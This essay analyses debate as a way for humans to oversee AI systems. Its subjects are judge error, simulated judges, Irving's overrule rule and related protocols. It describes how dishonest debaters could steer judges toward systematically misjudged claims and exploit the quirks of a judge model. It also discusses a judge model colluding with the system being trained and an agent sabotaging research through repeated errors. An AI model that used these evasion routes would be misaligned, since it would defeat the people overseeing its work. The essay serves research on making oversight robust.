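For M to find the truth, a tree of arguments must be a suitable way to look for it, the judges must be competent, and small changes in their judgments must not flip the conclusion. The sketch gives each claim a number. The part about judges looks like this, where a defeater is a possible fact that would undermine a piece of evidence:

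| Label | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim C4.5 | Simulated human judges are competent to assess how debates end |
| Claim C5.1 | The human judgments have limited systematic error |
| Claim C5.2 | The simulation has limited systematic error compared with the human judgments |
| Evidence E6.1 | Trial debates, in support of C5.1 |
| Defeater D6.1 | It is unclear what level of systematic error is low enough |
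| Defeater D6.2 | Results from checkable subjects may not carry over to others |
| Defeater D6.3 | Judges may have biases that nobody knows about |

Whether claim C5.1 is true depends on what debaters ask people as well as on the people themselves. A commenter on the sketch asked why anyone needs debate in a field where human input is already good. Buhl and colleagues answered that debate extends good human input to more questions, because judges see criticisms they could not have found but can still assess, and they rule on one small subclaim instead of a whole dispute. This is a fair answer for judges who are overwhelmed by complexity, but it is less reassuring for the flagged training run, where people get the small final claim wrong.

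M can also fail when every judgment is right. A debater might use "safe" to mean "passed the tests" in one subclaim and "harmless" in another. Both subclaims are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, and a judge who sees only one subclaim can't notice the change in meaning. Buhl and colleagues list this as a defeater of the claim about the structure of debate. Anyone running trial debates would need to distinguish such cases from judging errors, because better judges would not prevent them.

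### When the full computation is wrong too

The shortcut alone does not explain crux steering, because M relies on the same judge. A debate follows a single path that the debaters choose. M follows every path, which would seem to leave them nothing to steer, but the judge's errors can still affect its output.

Suppose the judge of Alice's false claim that there are 173 primes below 1,024 believes that 91 is prime, whatever Bob says. M checks every way in which Alice could distribute her 173 primes. In most of them, Bob can lead the judge to a number that the judge gets right. But one version counts 91 as the extra prime and is otherwise correct. Because the judge accepts 91, Bob cannot successfully challenge this version. M therefore outputs that there are 173 primes, and a debate that matched M perfectly would have the same result.

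M protects against debaters overlooking a good reply, because it includes every reply. If the judge would accept that 91 is 7 times 13, M includes that argument and rejects Alice's claim. M doesn't help when the judge would still accept the false leaf after hearing everything Bob could say. More skilful debaters don't help either, because they bring debate closer to M, including its mistakes.

Irving has said much the same. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol in which Bob estimates the probability of each of Alice's subclaims. In the comments, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding claims as improbable. Bob could try to predict and copy the judge's ratings, but they may contradict each other. For example, a judge might accept "90% of the tests passed" and doubt "10%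 of the tests failed". Steiner thought Alice could catch Bob either for disagreeing with the judge about at least one of these claims, if he gave both the same probability, or for being inconsistent, if he copied the judge.

Irving replied by dividing safety into two questions: whether the full computation and every slightly altered version of it would be safe, and whether training for debate produces one of those versions. He said that systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question no, before the second is even considered, and called this "a big issue". He also thought that a protocol might be able to handle part of the problem by tolerating certain kinds of systematic error.

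M could also be built to tolerate systematic errors. According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, M can handle random error with enough questions, but it needs different questions to get around systematic error. For the flagged run, M might accept the 95% figure only if the judge also accepts it when the numbers are shown as counts from one realistic population. M's designer must then know which claims need a second version. Irving thinks avoiding every such error is a lot to expect of M.

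Another commenter on the sketch questioned whether anyone knows what M would conclude. A person may judge ordinary disputes sensibly, but M involves judging every argument that anyone could make, however strange. The commenter wondered whether this would produce good answers or crazy ones, and whether a real debate might even do better than M because it only approximates M. Nobody can run M, so experiments can't answer this directly, but they can test judges on some of the leaves.

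### Evidence from trial debates

The sketch proposes to support C5.1 with trial debates. In subjects such as mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. In other subjects, Buhl and colleagues suggest at least checking that the verdicts look reasonable and don't show known biases.

They leave open how much systematic error a safety case could accept. An average is little help in setting the limit. Let ε be the judge error fraction on ordinary questions, and let q be the share of those questions that belong to some claim type. Errors on that type can't exceed total errors, so

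error rate on the type ≤ ε / q

If the average error rate ε is 1%, a type that makes up 10% of questions can have an error rate of up to 10%, and a type that makes up 1% can have an error rate of 100%. A trial that establishes this average therefore places no limit on the error rate for types that make up 1% of questions or less, and debaters can make a rare type common. A useful limit must apply to the questions that debaters select.

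Showing that debate beats a weaker method isn't enough either. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes, who ran the physics debates at OpenAI, argued that experiments should use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and should test whether debate gets the right answer with very high reliability. An experiment that tests only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many participants, which pushes researchers towards cheap, shallow examples. Irving agreed that her experiments had held to a higher standard than some later ones.

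Trial debates also need material with known mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions, some correct and some flawed, to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. For most of the flawed solutions, experts recorded where the reasoning goes wrong or what the error is. The science set has 382 solutions that passed the experts' checks, and the experts wrote the flawed ones themselves.

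A researcher who knows where the error is can learn more than who won. Suppose Alice defends a flawed solution. If the debate ends on the recorded error and the judge accepts it, the judge is at fault. If the debate ends elsewhere, Bob may have missed the error, or he may have had a reason to avoid it, such as knowing that the judge would side with Alice. Some arguments in the programming set reach the right verdict on a piece of code for the wrong reason, and a trial that scored only verdicts would count these as successes.

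Recchia and colleagues similarly distinguish two reasons why debate might become less accurate as questions get harder. Judges may be struggling without erring in a way that rewards dishonesty, or the truth may be losing its advantage, in which case debaters on both sides will make more dubious arguments. Only the second would teach debaters to lie. Researchers could tell which is happening by checking whether the debaters point to genuine flaws.

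All of these problems have known answers, so D6.2 applies. Judges who do well on them might still do badly on the questions a research agent faces, such as which experiment to run next. Jacob Pfau, one of the sketch's authors, has suggested a partial solution. Debaters read a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. The textbook settles the answer, but because other correct proofs may exist, the debaters have to argue about what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau proposed the task to find out how often stable arguments exist. It would also show how people judge arguments about research taste when their verdicts can be checked, though mathematical taste may still be easier to judge than taste in AI research.

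The remaining defeater is that judges may have biases that nobody has thought to test for. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2022 question-answering experiment illustrates this risk, because an apparently encouraging result looked weaker once they examined how participants had used the model. Trained debaters could help find such biases. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that researchers can always record which questions the debaters bring to judges. Researchers could sample the leaves where debates end, give experts a week on each instead of ten minutes, and sort the disagreements by kind of claim. If one kind suddenly became common, it would deserve attention even if the first experts saw nothing wrong with it. Giving experts more time would not reveal a bias that they share.

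### Replacing the judge with a model

Training requires far more verdicts than people could give, so the sketch has an AI model imitate the human judges. Claim C5.2 is that this model adds little systematic error of its own. On any fixed set of yes-or-no questions,

share the model gets wrong ≤ share people get wrong + share on which the model and people differ

If, on the same set of questions, people are wrong 5% of the time and the model's answers differ from theirs 3% of the time, the model is wrong at most 8% of the time. The two rates can't be added if human error is measured on ordinary questions and imitation on a different set, and neither measurement covers the questions trained debaters will ask.

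Buhl and colleagues are mainly concerned that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They propose tests to show that the judge is incapable of doing this, which they think is plausible because it needs only human-level ability in a narrow field. Those tests would not cover unintentional failures to imitate human judgment. Wei Dai raised one such risk in the comments, that debaters may push the simulated judge towards questions unlike those it was trained on. Buhl and colleagues plan to keep the mix of questions similar during deployment and to continue training, possibly for the judge as well. Dai replied that the problem can arise earlier, while the debaters are still learning.

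A simulated judge also gives debaters more chances to learn its errors than a person would. In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, the players could test thousands of moves against the judge, and they found that it confused 5s with 8s. Debaters in training would not necessarily run such a search within each debate, but they would receive the same model's verdicts over millions of debates. Training would therefore reward them for learning any quirk the model has, including quirks that no human shares.

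*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides some evidence about model judges. A language model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this format with one in which the judge sees only the proposer's side. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The models come from Alibaba (Qwen), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Opus).

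| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |

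The three large gains are statistically significant, although the first shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge did much less checking after hearing from the critic, instead summarising the criticism as testimony. Five pairs are too few to confirm the pattern, but they show that adding a critic can make a judge model less careful.

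These scores compare verdicts with correct answers, so they don't test C5.2, which is about matching people. A model that correctly answered 2% for the flagged run would be a poor imitation of most people but a better judge. A company could in principle use such a model to support C4.5 and skip the human step. But for questions without known answers, human judgments may be the only training data, and a model that imitated them faithfully would copy their errors too.

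The most relevant figure on how well models imitate human judges comes from Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, where models playing the judges agreed with them on about two thirds of debate verdicts. Those models worked from descriptions of the judges and had no training on their verdicts, so a purpose-built simulation would probably do better. A safety case would need to show how much better, and whether the remaining disagreements cluster on particular claims.

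### Limiting the harm from remaining errors

Buhl and colleagues allow for imperfect judges and reduce the risk partly by limiting the subject matter. Their sketch excludes value judgments, and they expect moral and emotional bias to matter less in AI research than elsewhere. They still expect cognitive biases and failures of reasoning. Research agents will often make claims about error rates, rare events and how far a result generalises. The restriction does little about the type of claim with the best evidence of consistent error, because the question about the flagged training run is itself about AI research.

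Buhl and colleagues also restrict the deployment to a low-stakes setting, in which a few errors can't do serious damage. The company studies how an attack could work to estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research, then calculates how likely the agent is to take that many, given its error rate. Because nobody can tell which errors the judges will miss, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as though a hostile and highly competent agent had made it.

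This is a cautious assumption about how much harm each error does, but the calculation also depends on whether errors cluster. In an invented example, the agent takes 200 actions to produce a paper, 1% of its actions are wrong, and sabotage requires ten wrong actions. If errors occur independently, about 4 papers in 100,000 will contain ten or more. Now suppose that all the errors fall in the one paper in 50 that rests on a claim type judges handle badly, and that half of the actions behind each such paper are wrong. The agent's error rate is still 1%, but one paper in 50 has about 100 wrong actions, which makes successful sabotage 500 times as common.

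The sketch's calculation uses a probability distribution for the system error rate, so it could allow for such clusters if someone knew their size. Buhl and colleagues also have the company reset the agent and the datacentre after each paper, so that the agent can't spread a plan over several papers. Resetting would not remove a mistake that judges had taught the model in training, because the model would still have it afterwards.

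Repeating the debate about a finished paper has the same weakness. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, the chance that five in a row pass it is 1 in 100,000. If the paper's flaw is a type the judge gets wrong 60% of the time, the chance rises to about 1 in 13. If the simulated judge makes the same mistake every time, the paper always passes.

Buhl and colleagues agreed that the low-stakes argument is the sketch's weakest part and called it a stopgap. They eventually want to cover high-stakes settings, where a single error could be disastrous. They hope, among other things, that human error becomes rarer as the consequences get worse, leaving only harmless mistakes. People may well be more careful when they can see that a claim matters, but a debater who wins by steering has no reason to reveal the stakes. A claim about how to interpret a percentage looks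 the same in a minor paper as in a decision to release a model.

The low-stakes argument also depends on what the research is for. Buhl and colleagues suggest that an early system might do alignment research under these conditions to help prevent later catastrophes. In May 2026, three of them and Aleksandr Bowkis published *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* rather than a revised safety case. The paper argues that alignment lacks the feedback that lets other sciences correct their errors safely, because a company that trusts an overoptimistic assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. If so, one wrong paper about safety could matter far more than one about caching, even if both come from the same datacentre.

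That argument applies even if the agent isn't trying to sabotage anything, and even if each piece of evidence is sound on its own. Suppose ten safety tests share an assumption, and a judge treats them as ten independent reasons for confidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* doubts that existing forms of debate can handle this, because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The tests would share more assumptions if copies of one model did all ten.

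Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case. To address judges' errors directly, they also suggest giving judges the right tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Blocking could prevent a bad verdict without improving anyone's judgment, but a debater might also block true claims that judges would have got right.

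### Research on better judges

According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Anthropic's research agenda also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda for the institute's Alignment Project, has the most detailed list of questions about judges. It asks how to combine the judgments of people who know less than the model they are training, so that the model still learns to produce good outputs. It assumes that someone could in theory discover how good each output is, so it leaves aside disputes purely about values.

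One suggestion is to give more weight to judges who are confident, or to judges whose confidence has proved accurate. If 60% of a panel gets a claim wrong, the weighted vote will be right only when the correct judges carry, on average, more than one and a half times the weight of the others. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighting by confidence made almost no difference in groups where most members began with a false belief. Weighting judges by their record could do better, but only if the record covers the kind of claim in dispute, because a judge with an excellent record on code may still be 95% confident in a wrong answer about something else.

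AISI also asks whether it would help to pool several judges, let them confer or give them more time. Pooling makes the judgment less accurate on any claim that most of the judges independently get wrong. Discussion could correct a shared error if one judge can demonstrate the right answer, as with 7 times 13, but it could spread an error if the most persuasive judge is mistaken. Judges who take more time produce less training data. AISI notes that people should ideally decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions, where more thought would change little. A judge will spend too little time on a type of claim that is hard but looks easy.

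AISI notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. It asks whether similar signs exist for AI models. Debaters could learn to imitate any sign that appears in their text. AISI suggests using interpretability tools to look for signs, since these tools examine a model's internal workings and might be harder to fool.

In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Roger Dearnaley argued that research on oversight needs a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or under stress, and many of those mistakes are close to random. Manipulation causes mistakes in a direction someone has chosen. A single figure for judge error combines both kinds, although longer breaks might reduce the near-random mistakes without reducing those caused by manipulation.

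Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, offers a more precise description. One proposal written in response to the sketch would have judges rate the truth of every subclaim in a debate, say how confident they are, and only then choose a winner. Researchers would then calculate a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of true subclaims accepted) − z(share of false subclaims accepted)

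The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who accepts true and false subclaims equally often has a d′ of 0, while one who accepts 84% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones has a d′ of about 2. A similar measure, meta-d′, describes how well the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A large gap between d′ and meta-d′ could mean that the judge is good at telling true subclaims from false ones but doesn't know when to doubt a verdict.

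In debate, d′ is not enough on its own because it does not measure a judge's leaning towards accepting or rejecting claims. A judge who accepts 98% of true subclaims and 50% of false ones also has a d′ of about 2, but a dishonest proponent would much prefer that judge. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for this leaning, and an experiment would have to report both measures for each claim type. For claims about the probability that a flagged run contains sabotage, a judge who usually accepts a false answer of 95% and rejects the true answer of 2% has a negative d′, which an average over all subclaims could hide.

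The proposal includes a debater that learns to exploit human biases from a large collection of people's responses in psychology experiments. It would use techniques such as framing, and its opponent would not. A third AI system, trained on the same data, would flag subclaims that seemed likely to exploit a bias, and the experimenters would either hide those subclaims from the judge or show them with a warning. It is unclear whether a system that predicts people's choices in short laboratory tasks can recognise manipulation in a long argument. Hiding subclaims is riskier, because if the system wrongly flags a true subclaim that the honest debater needs, the judge never sees it.

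## A rule that lets one debater reject questions the judge may get wrong

If debaters can block claims, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, their power to block has to be limited. Otherwise, a debater could win every debate by blocking whatever subclaims the other side needed. Geoffrey Irving proposed a limit in May 2025 in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. His rule lets one debater, Bob, overrule the judge on a small share of all possible questions, and Bob chooses which ones.

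The share of questions on which Bob may overrule the judge should match the fraction the judge may get wrong. If people get at most 1% of questions wrong, Bob may overrule them on 1%. An honest Bob can then correct every mistake that would help a false claim. A dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true claim, so an honest Alice needs an argument that still holds after Bob has overruled some of the judge's answers.

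### What the rule assumes about the judge

Irving represents the judge as a function:

H : X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. H gives the probability of each answer to a question, which allows for people who answer the same question differently.

As with the panel of 11 judges, asking several people removes this noise only when most people would answer correctly. Irving seems to mean that the judge gets a question wrong when most people would, but doesn't say so explicitly.

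The ideal computation M had to get around such errors by itself, for instance by asking about the same thing in several ways. Irving starts instead from a simpler computation, N, which would give safe answers if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. To deal with the errors they do make, he adds an assumption, G:

Pr over x ∼ μ [ H is wrong on x ] ≤ ε

Here μ gives each question's probability of coming up, and ε is the judge error fraction. G limits the number of errors but doesn't specify which questions they affect. Irving hopes that other methods can handle errors when researchers already know which questions they affect, and the 95% answer to the flagged-run problem might be such an error.

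### Why Alice's argument must survive any ε-sized set of errors

Before the arguments begin, Bob picks a classifier R, which labels every question 0 or 1. Whenever the computation puts a question labelled 1 to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. His limit is:

Pr over x ∼ μ [ R(x) = 1 ] ≤ ε

In effect, Bob can replace H with any judge H′ whose answers differ from H's on at most a fraction ε of questions. Irving states his result for unbounded debaters, who can search for as long as they like. An unbounded Bob will find any allowed H′ under which N rejects Alice's claim, so Alice wins only if N accepts her claim under every allowed H′.

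Bob can choose a judge who is always right. Under G, people get at most an ε share of questions wrong, so Bob can label exactly those questions 1 and supply the correct answers. If Alice's claim is false, N then works only from correct answers and rejects it. Steering towards misjudged questions doesn't help her, because Bob has corrected them all.

If Alice's claim is true, a dishonest Bob can label questions that people get right and reverse the answers. Alice then needs an argument that holds up against any set of reversals within the limit. She may need a margin as large as 2ε, because people may already be wrong on an ε share of questions before Bob reverses another ε share.

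### An example with 10,000 questions

Suppose there are 10,000 questions, all equally likely under μ, and ε is 1%. People get at most 100 of the questions wrong, and Bob may label 100.

| Alice's claim | Her support | Bob's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 30 misjudged leaves, any one of which would be enough | Corrects all 30 | Alice loses |
| True | One leaf | Reverses it | Alice loses |
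| True | 50 leaves, all of which must hold | Reverses one | Alice loses |
| True | 101 separate proofs, each resting on its own leaf | Reverses 100 leaves | Alice wins with the last proof |
| True | 201 leaves, of which most must hold | Reverses 100, leaving 101 | Alice wins |

In the rows where her claim is true, people judge every leaf correctly unless Bob interferes. If the judge could also be wrong about 100 of the leaves, Alice would need 401 leaves to keep a correct majority despite both the judge's mistakes and Bob's reversals.

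The leaves must also be separate questions. If all 201 relied on one measurement, and the judge had to rule on whether it was sound, Bob could reverse that single ruling.

The prime-counting debate shows that under this rule a precise claim can lose even when it is true. Suppose the questions are whether each number below 1,024 is prime, and all are equally likely. A 1% limit then lets Bob change ten answers. If Alice falsely says that there are 173 primes because people think 91 is prime, Bob corrects the answer for 91 and wins. But if she truthfully says 172, he can reverse the answer for 2 and still win. Even with a judge who makes no mistakes, he can move the count by ten in either direction. Alice could still safely claim that there are between 162 and 182 primes.

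The rule therefore guards against accepting falsehoods, but it also means rejecting some truths. If Alice loses, that doesn't show her claim is false. One way to check is to hold a second debate in which she defends the opposite claim. If she loses both, the answer is unknown. UK AISI describes a similar aim in a comment on its alignment team's research agenda, where it says the protocol should detect whether some ε share of errors could flip the answer and, if so, "report uncertainty".

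Alice should never win both debates, because under G every claim that survives is true. If she does, either people make more errors than ε allows or N is faulty. Researchers could look for pairs of debates that she wins without knowing the right answers, though this would miss a liar who only defended one side.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on the use. A company that asks whether a model is safe to release may prefer "unknown" to a mistaken yes. But if most of a research agent's true claims come back as unknown, the company gains little from using the agent. Training would also reward Bob for defeating those true claims, so he would learn to find the weakest leaf of an honest argument as well as the judge's mistakes.

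### Which questions count towards the limit

So far μ has been a list of equally likely questions. In practice someone must choose μ, and Irving calls his own protocol misleading as stated because it does not specify μ. It could be the natural distribution of ordinary questions or the induced distribution that trained debaters produce.

Irving warns that debaters may concentrate on very strange questions, most of which fall within a tiny share of the natural distribution. This is plausible in AI research. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, agents doing this research are likely to make mistakes unlike human ones and may offer arguments that people can't evaluate.

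Suppose people get 100 of the 10,000 questions wrong, and after training, half of all debates end on one of those 100, with each coming up equally often. The judge's error rate is then 1% on the natural distribution and about 50% on the induced one.

If the natural distribution sets Bob's limit, he can label all 100 bad questions, so the judge accepts no false claims. But the same limit can let him defeat true claims. If every debate about AI research draws on the same 80 unusual questions, they make up 0.8% of the natural distribution, so Bob can label all of them and defeat any claim in the field, however well supported.

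Suppose instead that the 1% limit applies to the induced distribution. Each bad question now accounts for 0.5% of the questions that reach the judge, so Bob can label only two of the bad questions, and Alice can use the other 98. Raising the limit to 50% would let him label them all, but it would also let him reverse the answers in up to half of all debates, which would defeat most true arguments.

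The rule works well on the induced distribution only if people rarely err on the questions that debaters choose. But debaters choose those questions partly because people get them wrong. The distribution also changes, because once Bob labels one kind of question, Alice has a reason to steer towards another, and researchers would have to measure again. They can at least record the induced distribution, whereas they may not know the natural one. For either distribution, as Irving notes, G remains an assumption.

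An experiment with images shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* extends Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, using a judge network that sees 4 of an image's 36 cells. A judge trained on random cells recognised 60.6% of handwritten digits when shown random cells. The experimenters then froze such judges and let a single agent choose both the answer to defend and the cells to show. As the agent became more capable, its answers became less accurate on all six sets of images, by between 3.1% and 22.8%.

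The experimenters also trained judges on cells that agents had selected. On the digits, these judges were 95.8% accurate when one agent chose all the cells, and 92.3% accurate in a short debate where two agents chose them. The judges had learned what selected evidence looks like, which is a reason to prepare human judges with questions from real debates. However, the networks learned from correct labels, which researchers don't have for many of the questions they want debate to answer.

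### A frozen copy of Bob

Even if researchers know μ, Bob can't write his classifier down, because it must label every question that could come up. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible questions even if each is only 300 binary digits long. Irving's solution is to use a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier. The idea of saving a copy of a debater comes from cross-examination.

The debate begins with the main question, and the protocol then saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. To find out whether a later question has the label 1, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets Cliff to the saved state. Alice and Bob both continue from the point where Cliff was saved, so Irving treats them as knowing what Cliff will do. When Cliff rejects a question that comes up in the debate, Bob sets the answer.

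Because of the reset, Cliff doesn't remember earlier questions, so it can't become stricter as the debate goes on or change its verdict on a question in response to Alice's later arguments.

Before the debate starts, the protocol also draws questions from μ and counts how many Cliff rejects. For example, in a sample of 10,000, a copy that rejects 1% of all questions will reject about 100, and one that rejects 2% will reject about 200. A cut-off at 150 will almost always separate the two. Since only Cliff responds, this check uses no human time.

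In the flagged-run debate, the main question might be whether to throw the run away. Alice later argues that a flagged run is 95% likely to contain sabotage. Cliff, who knows that people neglect base rates, rejects the question of whether she is right, and Bob answers no. He doesn't have to convince the judge by restating the figures as counts, because the judge never rules on that question.

That example is easy because the mistake is well known. Irving worries that Cliff would need to have thought out a great deal in advance. When Cliff is saved, Alice has not yet made her argument, and there may be far more doubtful questions than the limit allows. If people might misjudge 3% of all questions and the limit is 1%, Cliff must predict which third of those doubtful questions Alice could use. A subtle flaw in a program may look important only after several rounds of argument. By then Bob may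 understand it, but Cliff, who was saved before the argument began, still doesn't.

It would help to build Cliff gradually, with a new copy at each stage of the debate. Irving isn't sure how to do this, because different branches of the argument can put the same question to the judge. Suppose two branches each get half of the 1% limit, and both rely on the detector's false-alarm rate being 5%. The copy in one branch might reject the question of whether the rate is 5%, while the copy in the other accepts it. Bob could then treat the rate as wrong in one branch and right in the other, though no single set of judging errors would produce both answers. Dividing the limit between branches doesn't prevent this.

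The equilibrium also becomes less certain for debaters with limited computing power, who can only account for sets of errors they can describe efficiently. A whole claim type, such as the probability of a rare cause after a positive test, is easy to describe, so Bob could label it. He couldn't label errors that follow no pattern, though Alice would also find those hard to locate. Alice may still have an advantage, since she needs only a few errors that suit her claim, while Bob must recognise whichever ones she finds. Irving's tentative intuition is that some useful guarantee would remain.

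### Setting the limit

Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε. Irving suggested using better-resourced expert teams where possible, and otherwise raising ε until the protocol stops being useful, then reducing it slightly. The rule lets us see the downsides of each approach.

Suppose researchers draw 1,000 questions from μ, and experts find that the judge got eight wrong. The estimated error rate is 0.8%, but with this sample the true rate could be about 1.6%. With 10,000 equally likely questions, a majority argument that is safe wherever the errors fall needs 321 leaves at 0.8% and 641 at 1.6%. Researchers who set the limit cautiously would therefore reject more true claims. The estimate also leaves out mistakes the experts share with the judge, and it applies only to questions drawn from μ, a distribution that Irving says is hard to know.

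Such a check needs questions that experts can answer and judges often can't. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes experiments on tasks that human specialists can do but unaided people and the AI systems of the time can't. These experiments can show how often ordinary judges go wrong on questions specialists can answer, but not on research questions that no specialist has settled.

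Irving's second answer could set the limit too low. Suppose the largest workable limit is 1% and people get 3% of the 10,000 questions wrong. Bob can then correct only 100 of the 300 mistakes. If Alice is lying, she still can't win with one misjudged leaf, because she needs more than 100 that all support her claim. That many would be hard to find if errors were scattered across unrelated subjects, but easier if they cluster by claim type. For example, Alice could claim that most of 201 flagged runs contain sabotage, and a judge who neglects base rates would agree with her about every run. After Bob corrected 100 of those verdicts, she would still have a majority of 101.

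### The halting problem

Wei Dai also doubted that many true claims could survive the rule. His analogy replaces the human judge with an oracle that always correctly determines whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, which no ordinary program can solve for every case. Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops, and μ assigns every program equal probability.

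Alice can ask the oracle about related programs, but these are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can label every one of them and change the answers. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob picks his classifier after seeing the main question. Irving replied only about how to set ε. But in the version with Cliff, the protocol saves the copy after the question is set, so Bob does see the question first.

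As the analogy shows, the rule awkwardly gives Bob more labels when the list of possible questions is longer, because his limit is a share of all questions. With 10 million equally likely questions and a limit of 1%, he has 100,000 labels, more than most arguments could ever use. Alice would still lose even if the judge, like the oracle, were perfect on the subject in dispute.

One possible fix is to save Cliff before anyone sets the main question. In principle, this doesn't hurt an honest Bob, because his best choice is to label the questions people get wrong, and those don't depend on the main question. It also stops a dishonest Bob from aiming his labels at one claim. But Cliff would then have to predict people's mistakes in every subject. A dishonest Bob could also label the leaves that debates usually reach in advance, if he had learned from training which ones they are.

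### Errors that follow a pattern

The rule allows Bob to choose any set of questions within the limit, including sets that no real person would get wrong. He can reverse the judge's ruling that 2 is prime as easily as a ruling about base rates. Roger Dearnaley's comment that human errors have a complex structure suggests a way to narrow his choice. If research showed that almost all of people's mistakes on the 10,000 questions fell within 400 of them, the rule could restrict Bob's 100 labels to those 400. A true argument resting on a single leaf outside the 400 would then survive.

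The list could miss a claim type nobody had thought to test, leaving Bob with no labels for it. The judge's errors depend on the judge's state as well as the question. If a judge would get a question right in the morning and wrong late at night, a classifier that sees only the question can't tell the two cases apart.

*Can we trust the judge?* proposes a third AI system that hides or flags manipulative subclaims. This proposal also relies on patterns in human error, but it doesn't limit how many subclaims the system can hide, so an honest Alice has no guarantee comparable to Irving's.

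Dearnaley would like AI systems to study human error. He accepts that they would already have to be close enough to aligned to want to do this research well, and suggests that debate could help people check whether they are. Those debates would take place before the research was finished, when nobody had yet identified the judges' errors.

### Later work

One open problem listed in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is whether Bob, the estimator in prover-estimator debate, could use a version of this rule to prevent questions to the judge that exploit systematic human bias. In the protocol described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the final round uses the human judgment instead of Bob's probabilities. Even if Bob correctly estimated a 2% chance that the flagged run contains sabotage, the judge could overrule him. Bob would need to be able to reject questions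 at that point, with a limit on how often he could do so.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar tolerance for error without a second debater. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most an ε share of the answers the judge gives during the computation are changed. If a changed answer alters later questions, the computation continues with the new questions, and only answers changed directly count towards the share.

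This way of counting avoids the difficulty in Dai's analogy, because the allowance no longer grows with the number of possible questions. If an argument has 501 leaves and needs most of them to hold, a 1% allowance covers five reversals. Alice keeps her majority if 256 leaves are in her favour, since 251 remain after five reversals. But judges must be wrong about no more than 1% of the questions in that particular argument, which is a strong assumption if a dishonest system chose the questions.

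In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, a single AI system first commits cryptographically to a full list of the judge's answers, so it can't change the list later. It also proves that the computation reaches the claimed result from those answers. The verifier then asks the judge a random sample of the questions. With ε at 1%, 200 checks are enough. If more than 1% of the listed answers differ from the judge's own, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most about 13.5%. The checks can detect a system that misreports what the judge would say, but they can't detect the judge's own errors.

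Chen and colleagues rely on the computation being robust to the judge's mistakes, and suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing could help with the flagged run, as it could for M. Asking more people would help less, because human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, according to UK AISI.

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust in their sense. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also limits how much a conclusion can depend on a few subclaims, but it assumes the judge's answer at the leaf is correct.

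## Protocols that limit how much depends on one subclaim

Irving's rule helps an honest Bob who has found the false subclaim but can't persuade the judge. A debate can also fail because Bob never finds it. Two protocols address this by favouring arguments that small errors in the subclaims can't overturn. They also guard against some judging errors, though not the ones a dishonest Alice would choose to exploit.

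### A flaw that neither debater can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. Barnes and Christiano use this number to explain obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice falsely claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. So he guesses, Alice splits the range he picks, and they continue until the range is small enough to check. That range almost certainly contains no factor, so the judge correctly accepts Alice's final subclaim and she wins despite her false original claim.

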